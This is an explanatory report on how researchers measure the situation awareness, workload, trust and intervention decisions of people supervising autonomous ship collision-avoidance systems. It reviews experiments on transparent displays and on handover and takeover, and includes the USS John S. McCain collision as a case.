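The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while the simulation continues and the displays stay on. The operator says when it is convenient to take a question, and the researcher records the answer and the time it took. An operator who already knows that own ship must give way might answer in one second. One who knows where to find the answer might need four seconds, and one who has lost track of the encounter might need fifteen.

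This captures the skill of knowing where to look, which SAGAT leaves out. But a slow answer can also mean that the operator was busy with another ship, and SPAM scores correlate with workload. The option to postpone a question makes this problem worse. In the crossing encounter, an operator would probably postpone the question just as the system announced its turn, when the researcher most wants to know what the operator understands. Response times also mean little without accuracy, because a quick guess looks like good awareness.

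SPAM detected expected differences in 64% of studies, a smaller share than SAGAT did. It also isn't clearly less disruptive than SAGAT. SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in six of the 15 studies that tested for these effects, although one study in construction found it less intrusive than SAGAT.

The method's main advantage is that it works where nobody can stop the ship. Moens and colleagues note that someone playing a part in the scenario can ask the questions. At a remote operations centre, a colleague posing as a shore traffic controller could call and ask, "What are your intentions for the vessel on your starboard bow?" The operator would answer as part of the job, and a recording of the call would show how long the answer took.

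### Self-rating scales

The easiest method is to ask operators how aware they were. The best-known questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), has ten items in three groups, which *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply covers alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity. Understanding covers the amount and quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The score is:

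SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose two operators in the 12-knot case rate each item from 1 to 7, with invented totals. The first trusts the display, finds the encounter easy and doesn't know the ship is heading for a collision. This operator's totals are 18 for understanding, 6 for demand and 20 for supply, so the score is 18 − (6 − 20) = 32. The second has noticed that the radar and AIS speeds disagree and is trying to work out which is right. This operator's totals are 10 for understanding, 15 for demand and 20 for supply, so the score is 10 − (15 − 20) = 15. The first operator scores more than twice as high as the second, although only the second has noticed the fault.

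Most studies found no significant correlation between SART and SAGAT or SPAM. SART scores tend to follow confidence and workload, and operators rate themselves more highly after a good outcome, whatever they knew at the time. Interviews can have a similar weakness. After their harbour runs, Christensen and colleagues asked operators, "Did you understand what the autonomy did?" Researchers can't mark a yes as right or wrong, but they could check an operator's description of what the ship did and why.

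Self-ratings are useful for measuring confidence. After each SAGAT question, the operator can state how sure they are of the answer. An operator who is wrong will probably look again if unsure, but has no reason to if certain. Moens and colleagues describe QUASA, a tool that records accuracy and confidence separately in this way. In one study, people with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate on QUASA.

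### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records where the operator looks, for how long and in what order. It works continuously without interrupting the operator, so a researcher can see whether and when attention moved to the target. The recording is most useful when the researcher ties it to an event. In the crossing encounter, for example, if the AIS signal disappears after four minutes, the researcher can measure how long the operator takes to look at the sensor table.

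Looking, however, is only part of level 1 awareness. On the Royal Majesty, an eye tracker would have recorded the officers looking regularly at the GPS receiver, but it would not have shown that they missed its warning letters. Eye tracking gives stronger evidence that an operator missed a fault than that they noticed it, because an operator who never looked at the only display showing the fault can't have seen it there.

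Ten studies in one of the reviews that Moens and colleagues examined compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it. Four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. Direct measures of awareness agreed more closely with the number and length of looks than with blinking or pupil size, which people don't control. Where eye tracking and the direct measures disagreed, eye tracking was more closely associated with performance, so it may capture something useful that the direct measures miss.

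The equipment also needs calibrating for each person, can be uncomfortable with glasses and is less reliable in changing light. Such changes are a bigger problem on a ship's bridge, which is dark at night, than in a control centre with steady lighting.

### Detection time and the quality of intervention

Performance is what ultimately matters to safety, but measuring it can't replace questioning the operator, because a good result doesn't prove good awareness. In the 12-knot case, an operator who turns early to 040° out of habit avoids a collision without ever knowing there was a fault. An operator may also understand the danger perfectly but take over too late because the controls are confusing.

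Detection time is the time between a fault becoming visible and the operator's first clear response. The researcher has to define that response in advance, because an operator may take control minutes after first suspecting a fault. A button marked "I doubt this" would record the suspicion itself, but it also reminds operators to be suspicious.

Average detection times can mislead when some operators never notice the fault. Suppose nine out of ten operators detect it with one display, after four minutes on average, and four out of ten detect it with another, after two minutes. The second display looks faster, but its average leaves out the six operators who missed the fault. The researcher should report the share of operators who detected the fault alongside the time they took.

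Useful measures of the intervention's quality are the smallest distance between the ships, compliance with the COLREGs, and whether the turn was large enough for the other ship to notice. The researcher should also check whether the manoeuvre created a new danger with a third vessel. A poor result may come from a late decision, a bad manoeuvre or both. An instructor can also rate the operator's behaviour, but Moens and colleagues found that observers often agreed less about awareness than about other skills, such as communication, probably because awareness isn't directly visible.

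### Workload and trust

Mental workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which asks about several factors, including mental demand, time pressure and effort. A quicker method is to ask the person for a single rating during the task. Pupil size, heart rate and brain activity can be measured continuously, but the readings are ambiguous because stress and other factors also affect them.

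Low workload can mean that a good display has made the situation clear, or that the operator hasn't noticed a problem. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, therefore treats workload, awareness and performance as separate outcomes. In the later experiment with 34 navigators, a workload questionnaire alone would have missed two effects of transparency. Greater transparency improved awareness without changing workload, but navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning.

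Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the system. A questionnaire measures this attitude, while the operator's decisions show actual reliance. The two can differ because an operator who distrusts the software may still accept its manoeuvres when there is no time to check them. High trust suits a system that is nearly always right but is dangerous with one that often fails, so researchers have to compare trust with the system's reliability in the encounters tested.

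*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) measured workload, trust and the use of automated advice, but not situation awareness. In it, 131 students accepted or rejected a program's advice on which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They rated their workload from 1 to 10 after each decision and filled in a six-item trust questionnaire after each block of 100 decisions. With a more transparent display, trust rose and workload fell, but the students did not reject more of the faulty advice.

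### Scoring decisions to intervene

A supervisor who approves or rejects manoeuvres can make two kinds of error, which are approving a faulty manoeuvre and rejecting a sound one. The percentage of correct decisions mixes them together. Suppose three operators each judge 40 manoeuvres, of which 8 are faulty:

| Operator | Faulty ones rejected (of 8) | Sound ones rejected (of 32) | Correct decisions | d' |
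|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 85% | 1.8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 77.5% | 1.8 |

Operator B approves every manoeuvre and catches no faults, but scores only five percentage points below A and higher than C, who catches the most faults. Most of the manoeuvres are sound, so an operator can score well without detecting the faulty ones.

Signal detection theory separately measures an operator's ability to tell faulty manoeuvres from sound ones and their general tendency to reject manoeuvres. It assumes that every manoeuvre causes the operator some doubt, that faulty ones cause more on average, and that the operator rejects a manoeuvre when the doubt passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average doubt for faulty and for sound manoeuvres, measured in standard deviations. A d' of zero means the operator can't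 tell the two apart.

The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty manoeuvres that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that the operator rejects. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Spreadsheets have it built in. For operator A, the hit rate is 6/8 = 0.75 and the false-alarm rate is 4/32 = 0.125:

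d' = 0.67 − (−1.15) = 1.82

Operator C has the same d' but a lower threshold, and so rejects more often, whether or not rejecting is correct. The bias measure c, which is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, is +0.24 for A, who leans towards approving, and −0.24 for C, who leans towards rejecting. C may need to know that the system is usually right, while an operator with a low d' needs better information or training.

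Operator B's rates are both zero, and z of zero is minus infinity, so the formula leaves d' undefined. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers then take d' as 0. A common correction, which replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of manoeuvres that rate is based on, would give B a d' of about 0.6. B would appear to have some ability only because the numbers of faulty and sound manoeuvres differ (8 and 32).

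d' can rise without operators catching more faults. In the experiment on uncrewed vehicles, it rose with the more transparent display only because the students accepted more of the correct advice. (That experiment counted accepting correct advice as a hit, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d' unchanged.) On a ship, an unnecessary takeover usually does less harm than a missed fault, so researchers should always report the hit rate for faults next to d'.

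The formula also assumes that operators' doubt varies as much across faulty manoeuvres as across sound ones. This may not hold if some faults are obvious and others subtle. Researchers can test the assumption by asking operators to rate their doubt on a scale of, say, 1 to 6, but not from approve-or-reject decisions alone.

Measurement is harder when faults are rare. If one manoeuvre in a hundred is faulty, an operator who approves everything is right 99% of the time, while one with A's hit and false-alarm rates is right only 87% of the time. A test would need about 800 manoeuvres to include eight faults, which would take 67 hours at five minutes each. Even eight faults give an imprecise estimate of d', which would have been 1.5 instead of 1.8 if A had caught one fewer, and 2.3 if A had caught one more.

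Researchers therefore make faults more common than they would be at sea. In the experiment on uncrewed vehicles, a quarter of the advice was wrong, partly to provide enough data. But people who see a fault every few minutes learn to expect one. On a ship whose software is almost always right, the same operators would probably reject less of its advice and have a lower hit rate.

A more realistic test would give each operator a long run of sound manoeuvres with a single fault near the end. With 40 operators, the hit rate is the share who catch the fault, and the false-alarm rate is the share of earlier manoeuvres they wrongly flag. Combining their decisions into one d' makes sense only if the operators are similar in ability and caution. Each operator can take the test only once, because anyone who has encountered the fault will be looking for another.

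## What experiments show about transparent displays

With a more transparent display, an operator may understand the traffic and the system's plan better, accept the system's manoeuvres more often, or catch more of its errors. One can occur without the others. In the example where the target makes 12 knots instead of 10, an operator can understand the display perfectly, agree with the software's decision to hold course, and still not prevent the collision.

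In this research, compliance means following a system's advice. Compliance is desirable only when the advice is correct, so an experiment must include some wrong advice to show whether a display helps people detect errors. Few experiments with navigators have done this.

### Expectations from other industries

The first evidence came from outside shipping. A review by van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experimental studies that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. None dealt with navigating a ship; more than half were military, and the others covered cars, aircraft, robots, civil defence and a nuclear control room.

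Nine of the studies measured situation awareness. Some found that it improved with transparency, others found no difference, and none found that it got worse. Only two studies reported a higher workload. The results were most promising when people judged a system's proposals or supervised the system and could step in, which is close to what the operator of an autonomous ship does, so there was good reason to expect transparency to help at sea.

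The evidence had weaknesses, though. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. One of the few studies with experts, Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, had mixed results across three experiments in which licensed operators ran a nuclear plant. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and the screens showed its activity beside each one. Operators responded faster to faults and detected more of the plant's deviations from normal.

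The benefits disappeared in the third experiment, in which an automated agent carried out a whole start-up procedure and reported its activities on separate screens. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with the extra screens detected fewer deviations and checked the plant's readings less often.

A collision avoidance system resembles the automation in the third experiment, because it takes over a whole procedure from the operator. But the separate screens may have been the problem, since operators couldn't watch the plant while reading about the agent. The third experiment changed both the automation and where the information appeared, so it can't show which mattered.

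### Thirty-four navigators and sixteen traffic situations

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports the largest controlled experiment on a transparent collision avoidance display. In the experiment, 34 navigators interpreted what a collision and grounding avoidance system showed them in sixteen traffic situations. The four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

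The experiment was partly meant to test whether transparency still works in difficult traffic. In their preparatory work, van de Merwe and colleagues defined complexity by own ship's room to manoeuvre. In a simple situation it could turn any way to avoid a collision, while in a complex one something such as a buoy or another vessel ruled out certain manoeuvres. The crossing encounter is simple by this definition, but a shoal to the north-east that blocked the turn to 040° would make it complex. They drew up 70 situations, including some with no risk of collision, and two independent navigators spent a day and a half checking whether they were realistic.

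Van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency improved navigators' awareness without adding to their workload, although showing the system's reasoning slowed them down. Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and slowed them down, however much the display showed. The exception was level 2 awareness, or comprehension, because navigators with a more transparent display understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic.

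That exception is the most useful result for designers. In open water, a navigator can usually guess why own ship turns to starboard. If a shoal blocks the turn and the ship slows down instead, the plan alone looks odd, and the navigator has to search the chart for a reason. A display that marks the blocked courses shows the reason. This explanation is a guess, but it suggests that the analysis layer is most valuable when the system does something unusual.

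The extra reading time would hardly matter at the start of the crossing encounter, but it could matter a great deal to someone supervising six ships with three more displays to read. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying their results where time is critical.

This is the best evidence so far that transparency helps navigators understand a collision avoidance system, but it doesn't show that they would catch the system's mistakes. The navigators interpreted information and did not have to take over a ship. The situations developed in the preparatory work also left out technical failures, and own ship was never in conflict with more than one vessel at a time. When the ship's picture of its surroundings is correct, an operator who learns that picture also learns the actual situation, so the results can't separate knowledge of one from knowledge of the other.

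The University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024), a summary of van de Merwe's doctoral work, goes further and states that transparency makes it easier for operators to decide whether to intervene. That is a reasonable hope, since understanding a plan is a first step towards judging it, but deciding whether to intervene is a different task. In a 2023 talk, van de Merwe listed "acceptance vs intervention" among the open challenges.

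### Seeing what happens next

Designers who can show only part of the system's processing need to know which part helps most. Two simulator studies suggest that navigators value information about the future most.

Madsen and colleagues tested transparency layers of labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured awareness with SAGAT and asked participants how satisfied they were. Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness, or projection. In a later talk, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Madsen (2024) called the system's projection the most important element and reported improved level 3 awareness. The gain did not extend evenly to levels 1 and 2.

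The other study, *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022), tested Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a decision aid from the Finnish marine technology company Wärtsilä. AIM suggests changes of course or speed, and its "play ahead" function simulates the suggested manoeuvre on the electronic chart. Seven of the 19 Swedish participants were final-year students, and the others included officers, pilots and instructors. They sailed in groups of three, each in charge of one ship on a simulated bridge, through encounters of about 25 minutes in calm weather and good visibility. Each participant sailed some encounters with AIM and others without it.

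In group interviews afterwards, participants said the "play ahead" feature did the most for safety. It showed them the result of a manoeuvre and when they could return to their route. This is hard to work out in one's head, especially when a small turn, like the 10° one in the crossing encounter, brings the ships closer together.

AIM's projections assume that other ships keep their course and speed, but in the trial other participants were steering those ships and could turn at any moment. In the 12-knot case, "play ahead" would show own ship passing safely in front of the target, and the moving picture might be more convincing than a CPA figure. The aid's suggestions also depend on the CPA limit, which Aylward and colleagues set to 0.5 miles. In the original encounter the CPA was 0.54 miles, so the aid would probably have suggested nothing.

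Participants' opinion of the aid depended heavily on whether its suggestions matched their own plans. One described a matching suggestion as "a confirmation of my decision which felt good". If a suggestion differed from a participant's plan early in an encounter, the participant tended to dismiss the aid as useless or even dangerous. If the early suggestions matched, participants were more forgiving of later ones that did not. On an autonomous ship, a series of sensible manoeuvres could similarly make an operator too tolerant of a later bad one.

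They also liked the aid because it was easy to use and had no unnecessary functions, even though several called it a "black box" and wanted to know how it arrived at its suggestions. A high rating can therefore reflect a good interface rather than an understanding of the system.

The interviews are good evidence of how navigators use such an aid, but Aylward and colleagues did not score situation awareness or count errors caught. Fifteen of the 19 participants were also positive about automated decision support before they started.

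### Passive operators

Madsen and colleagues saw a tendency towards passive decision-making in their trials. Participants in the Wärtsilä trial had feared a similar effect, that some navigators would take shortcuts and stop thinking for themselves.

Operators are sometimes right not to intervene. Madsen lists refraining from intervention "when necessary" among the lessons of the work, alongside better performance. An operator who takes over from a system that is handling an encounter well can make matters worse, for example by turning back towards a target that own ship was about to clear. However, not intervening is dangerous if the system is wrong.

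Counting interventions can't show whether a display has improved an operator's judgement. If operators intervene in four encounters out of ten with a plain display and two out of ten with a transparent one, the transparent display may have prevented two unnecessary interventions or two necessary ones. To tell the difference, the researcher has to know which manoeuvres were faulty.

### Following good and bad advice

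Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, included faulty advice. American psychology students worked online for about 45 minutes on a much simplified collision-avoidance task. Each student controlled one ship while another approached on the screen. After 16 seconds, a decision aid named Caskade recommended a turn to the left or right, or no turn. The student had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn of 15° or 30° either way, and then received a score.

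Caskade gave each possible turn three penalties, each between 0 and 1, for passing too close, leaving the original course and breaking the collision rules. It recommended the turn with the lowest total, so it could advise a student to break a rule. For example, if a right turn scored 0.9 for distance, 0.4 for course and 0 for rules (1.3 in total), and a left turn scored 0, 0.2 and 1 (1.2 in total), Caskade would recommend the left turn even though it broke the rules.

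In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took these three criteria into account and that it was not perfect. It was right 28 of the 32 times it recommended a turn. Pharmer and colleagues compared the results with those of an earlier study, in which the aid had ignored the collision rules. Compliance with turn advice rose from 66% to 72%, and compliance with faulty advice fell from 85% to 68%. Compliance rose most, from 48% to 61%, when the aid correctly advised a left turn, which went against the rule the students had learned.

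A student who knows only that the aid says "left" may suspect that it does not take the rule into account. Once the student knows that it does, the advice looks more like a deliberate exception. An operator might react similarly to an autonomous ship that turned to port in the crossing encounter. But an operator should question a port turn across the target's bow, so the display would need to give the reason for the exception, not just show that the software takes the rules into account.

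The experiment doesn't show that the explanation caused the improvement, because the aid's calculation changed between the two studies, the scoring began to reward students for following the rules, and different students took part. A fair test would give the same aid to two groups and explain its criteria to only one. The paper is also inconsistent about safety. It reports an improvement in passing distance in the results of the first experiment, but states in the general discussion that there was none.

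### Confidence ratings

The second experiment was a fairer comparison. Fifty-six students used the same aid, and half of them also saw its confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. The aid was now right on 24 of 32 turns. The confidence ratings had no significant effect on compliance, passing distance or trust.

The sensitivity measure d', which is zero when people can't tell faulty advice from sound, puts the results of both experiments on one scale. These values come from the group percentages, so they are rough:

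| Group | Followed sound turn advice | Followed faulty advice | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, criteria explained | 72% | 68% | 0.1 |
| Experiment 2, no confidence rating | 74.5% | 51.3% | 0.6 |
| Experiment 2, confidence rating | 76.2% | 60.6% | 0.4 |

In the first experiment, students complied more than those in the earlier study, but they followed faulty advice almost as often as sound advice. In the second, the group with confidence ratings followed more of the faulty advice, although the difference could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from about 8 percentage points less to 26 points more, so the experiment can't rule out that the ratings did real harm or helped a little.

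The ratings themselves may explain why they didn't help:

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was correct | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (9 turns) | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate (11 turns) | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Difficult (12 turns) | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The aid's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but its displayed confidence varied by no more than 15. A student who saw 67% on one turn and 76% on the next had little reason to treat the two recommendations differently, although recommendations like the first were wrong two times in five and those like the second were never wrong. The last column, which covers both groups, shows that students already followed less advice on difficult problems. Pharmer and colleagues think the students had learned from their scores that the aid was less reliable on those problems.

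The result is evidence against showing a vague percentage, but it doesn't rule out showing uncertainty in other ways. An operator cannot check "Confidence 67%". A CPA given as a range, with the reason for the range, would at least show which quantity is uncertain, but the experiment did not test that kind of display. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that pictures of a manoeuvre's outcome, or a simple comparison of passing distances, might work better.

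The aid's advice counted as faulty if it was the opposite of the best manoeuvre for distance, course and rules combined, so faulty advice was not necessarily dangerous. In the second experiment, students who followed faulty advice passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. Either the published figures are reversed, or following the faulty advice was safer. The experiments show how well students recognised advice that scored badly, which is not quite the same as recognising an imminent collision.

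### Newer tests

Research since late 2025 has added new kinds of display but has not filled this gap. In a small test by Christensen and colleagues, five people supervised ferries from shore and had to deal with something unusual in the water. All five recognised the problem at least in part, took over safely and brought the vessel to the nearest dock without a collision. They agreed that the system's help was better than none.

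But the system announced the problem with a banner, so the test was closer to a handover than to a takeover. It used no scores and no comparison group. The banner and the written explanation were on the upper screen and the map was on the lower one. The most practical finding was that people who watched the camera view often missed the predicted path and the age of the detection on the map, while those who watched the map paid less attention to how the scene was changing. As in the third nuclear experiment, information on one screen seems to have drawn attention away from another.

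Neither the four-officer study by Jose and colleagues nor the survey *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* tested whether people notice a system's errors. Among the survey's 66 respondents, trust did not differ significantly by age or time at sea, so students may be acceptable stand-ins for officers in studies of how much people trust an assistant. This result doesn't show that students are as good as officers at spotting a bad manoeuvre.

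### Why the results differ

Experience explains part of the difference between the navigators' results and the students'. A navigator who reads "crossing, own ship gives way" can compare it with years of similar encounters. The psychology students had just learned two simplified rules, so even a full account of the aid's reasoning might have meant little to them. But experience also has a drawback, because navigators have their own plan and, as in the Wärtsilä trial, may judge a system by whether it agrees with that plan.

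Time pressure probably matters too. Van de Merwe and colleagues' navigators needed longer to take in the system's reasoning, and the students had only eight seconds to decide. An explanation that helps an officer with ten minutes could be useless to one with eight seconds. The crossing encounter leaves about eight minutes for a normal turn, but close manoeuvring in a harbour may leave a time closer to the students' eight seconds.

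The studies also gave participants different information. The navigators saw a plan and the reasons for it in a particular traffic situation, whereas the students saw either general criteria before they began or a percentage beside each recommendation. Only the navigators' displays included facts about the target that a person could use to check the system's decision.

The students also got more feedback than operators do. They saw a score after every turn, so they could learn how often the aid failed. When a ship at sea passes too close to another, there is usually no accident, and the operator may never find out that the system had the other ship's speed wrong. Operators could learn more from their own voyages if control centres replayed such encounters with them.

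### Better awareness without better error detection

There is fairly good evidence that transparency improves awareness, and it also tends to make people follow a system more. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which transparency significantly increased reliance on automation. If the system is usually right, more reliance can improve the average result even if people catch no more errors than before.

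That is what happened in the experiment with 131 students and uncrewed vehicles. However, at least one study in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that people became better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. Transparency can help with errors, but not reliably.

A transparent display probably helps operators catch an error only if it shows something that conflicts with the error. A label that wrongly calls own ship the stand-on vessel gives the operator a chance to object, but more detail about a plan based on a false target speed only makes the mistake more convincing. An experiment could test this by giving every operator the same two faults, one visible in the system's reasoning and the other detectable only by comparing sensors.

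Such an experiment would have to be large, which may be why nobody has run it with navigators. Suppose half of all navigators would catch a certain fault with a plain display and 70% would catch it with a transparent one, which would be a major improvement in safety. If each navigator encounters the fault only once, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total of 186 is more than five times the number who took part in the largest of the ship experiments. Planting several faults in each session would reduce the number needed but lead the navigators to expect them. A more practical solution is for several maritime academies to run the same scenario in their own simulators and pool the results.

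## Keeping awareness through a watch and taking over control

The navigators in these experiments knew that an encounter was coming. On a real watch, an operator may see nothing of interest for hours and then have a few minutes to notice a problem, understand it and turn the ship. A good display helps only if the operator is still paying attention or can catch up quickly.

### How awareness fades when the software does the work

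People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a master's thesis from Leiden University, traces the evidence to an experiment Mackworth published in 1950, in which people watched a clock and noted each time it skipped a second. Their performance dropped sharply after half an hour, and a watch at sea commonly lasts four hours.

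In addition to the problem of boredom, Arholm cites research suggesting that attention shrinks when a task demands little of it. This underload is harder to spot than overload because the operator looks calm and has no backlog of work.

People come to trust software too much because, when it is nearly always right, checking it is nearly always a waste of effort. Experiments have found that people detect fewer failures in more reliable automation. Experience doesn't prevent this overreliance. In one experiment Arholm describes, pilots relied too much on automation more often than students did, although the task had nothing to do with flying. Warnings are not enough either. In a simulated flight task, people who had learned not to fully trust a decision aid still followed it when it failed, and they did worse overall than people without the aid.

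Skill fades more slowly, over months without use. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) doubts that remote operators who have long since lost the feel for handling a ship could steer one entirely by hand. He suggests that they order a heading and a speed instead. In the crossing encounter, the operator would order "040°" and leave the rudder to the autopilot.

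Researchers call the combined result being "out of the loop". The operator no longer follows what the system is doing, is slow to notice when to intervene, and performs worse after taking over. Porathe regards this as normal for someone who watches several ships, and harmless as long as the automation can handle the situation. The design problem is how to get the operator back into the loop in time.

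### Trust during a single encounter

Misplaced trust presumably builds up over many uneventful encounters, but the most relevant study of ships measured trust within single encounters. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) showed 26 seafarers simulated crossings much like the one in this report. A supposedly autonomous bulk carrier, in fact steered by an experienced ship operator behind the scenes, had to give way to a container ship on its starboard side. In separate runs, the participants saw the bulk carrier turn to starboard at the usual time, to port at the usual time, to starboard early, and to starboard at the last moment. After each run they rated how much they had trusted it at five stages, on a scale from 1 to 7.

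Participants' trust stayed steady during routine sailing, fell when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. The changes were small, with all averages between 3.6 and 3.9. Participants trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard, as the COLREGs require, than when it turned to port, even though the port turn also avoided the collision.

Trust was lowest halfway through the turn, which is a problem because an operator who loses confidence then may take over and steer back towards the target. But the participants could only watch, so the experiment doesn't show whether less trust would have led to more takeovers.

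The study also doesn't show how trust changes over weeks of work. Every run ended without a collision, and the order of the runs made no significant difference. To measure complacency, researchers would have to follow the same operators over many quiet watches and then introduce a failure.

### One intervention from start to finish

Suppose the collision avoidance system detects the target in the crossing encounter but cannot find an acceptable manoeuvre, so it calls the operator. This is a handover, and the operator first has to notice the call.

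Arholm's experiment gives some idea of how long people take to notice a problem without an alarm. Thirteen people with navigation experience monitored simulated ships from a control centre in four half-hour sessions. Three of the sessions contained an incident: another vessel broke the COLREGs, a vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, or a monitored ship's rudder failed. The system had no audible alarms or pop-up messages. Arholm measured reaction times from eye-tracking recordings, and the averages for the three incidents were 16, 55 and 65 seconds. In the incident with the slowest average, people who reacted later also passed closer to the other vessel.

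To regain situation awareness, the operator then has to find out which ship is calling, where the target is, who must give way, what the software has tried and how much time is left. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about a comparable situation on conventional ships, when a junior officer calls the captain to the bridge. On average, the captains said they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances to reach the bridge and understand enough to decide. The longest answers were 10 and 30 minutes, respectively. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

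These estimates are from memory, and people may not remember how long they were confused. The captains also arrived on a bridge where another officer had been following events and could explain them. An operator at a console doesn't have to walk anywhere, but may have only the information the software provides.

The operator must then decide what to do, which requires a workable alternative. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* warns that an override button gives operators only the appearance of control if they lack the information, understanding or opportunity to use it well. In the crossing encounter, an operator who presses the button without knowing which courses are safe might try a cautious 10° turn, which would bring the ships closer together.

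To act, the operator has to take control and give an order. Porathe suggests a joystick with a button on top that suspends the automation, so that one hand can do both. That saves time but makes it easy to take control by accident, so every screen should show the change.

A large ship responds slowly. The rudder moves first, then the ship begins to swing, and the course over the ground changes only later. An operator who watches only the track on the chart may think the order failed and give a larger one. Showing the rudder angle and rate of turn next to the order helps prevent this. If the rudder doesn't move at all, the operator has to find out whether the steering has failed or another station has control.

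### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, at 5:19 a.m. the captain noticed that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting the engines at the same time, and ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles. While making the change, the crew accidentally moved the steering to the second sailor's console as well. They also unlinked the two throttles.

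The helmsman's controls no longer worked, and the crew believed the ship had lost steering. The ship turned to port, into the tanker's path, and the two collided at 5:24. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. According to GlobalSpec's summary of the official findings, steering was available throughout, and about three minutes passed between the report of lost steering and the collision.

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* names the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The steering system was also in a backup manual mode, which lacked the normal mode's safeguard against one station taking the steering without the other's agreement.

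On an autonomous ship, the software, the bridge and a control centre ashore may each be able to steer, and an operator ashore can't look across the room to see who is steering. Each station should always show which station controls the steering and which controls the engines, since the two can be split between stations, as they were meant to be on the McCain. A transfer should take effect only when the receiving station accepts it. When the ship rejects an order, the message should give the reason, for example "steering is with the bridge".

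People from outside the shipping company may also need to take control. Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, rehearsed this on the MF Estelle, a small automated ferry in Stockholm. One operator ran the ferry from its bridge with the windows covered, to simulate control from shore. The exercise began with a dummy falling overboard, continued with a simulated battery fire and an evacuation, and ended with the ferry drifting after the operator lost control. The operator anchored it remotely, and firefighters towed it and then tried to steer it to the dock.

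During the exercise, the operator remained the ferry's master even after the firefighters boarded. But the firefighters had to do the physical work of a crew, and one firefighter doubted that all of them would be comfortable operating a computer screen. Costa and colleagues conclude that operators and rescue services need written rules on when command passes and what rescuers may operate on board.

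The exercise involved only one operator, who felt calmer and thought more clearly working at a distance than in a drill on board. However, the operator warned that an emergency could feel like a video game if the signs of danger on the screen were weak. At the busiest moments, the operator had to follow the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers at once, and described this as "too many external links".

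### An experiment with a handover and a takeover

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested both kinds of intervention with 32 participants. Each person first dealt with a handover and then with a takeover, in which they had to notice the problem themselves. Veitch and colleagues varied five factors:

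| Factor | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or gamer | Both had useful skills, and neither group did better than the other |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Ships supervised | 1 or 3 | Worse performance with 3 |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with less time |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

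The small effect of monitoring time is encouraging, but half an hour is short. In Mackworth's experiment, the sharp drop came only after that, and a long night watch also makes operators tired.

The result for gamers suggests that skill with screens and controls carries over to this work, which may interest companies that struggle to recruit seafarers. But it doesn't show that a gamer could replace a navigator in the crossing encounter, where the operator has minutes to think and the decision depends on knowing the COLREGs.

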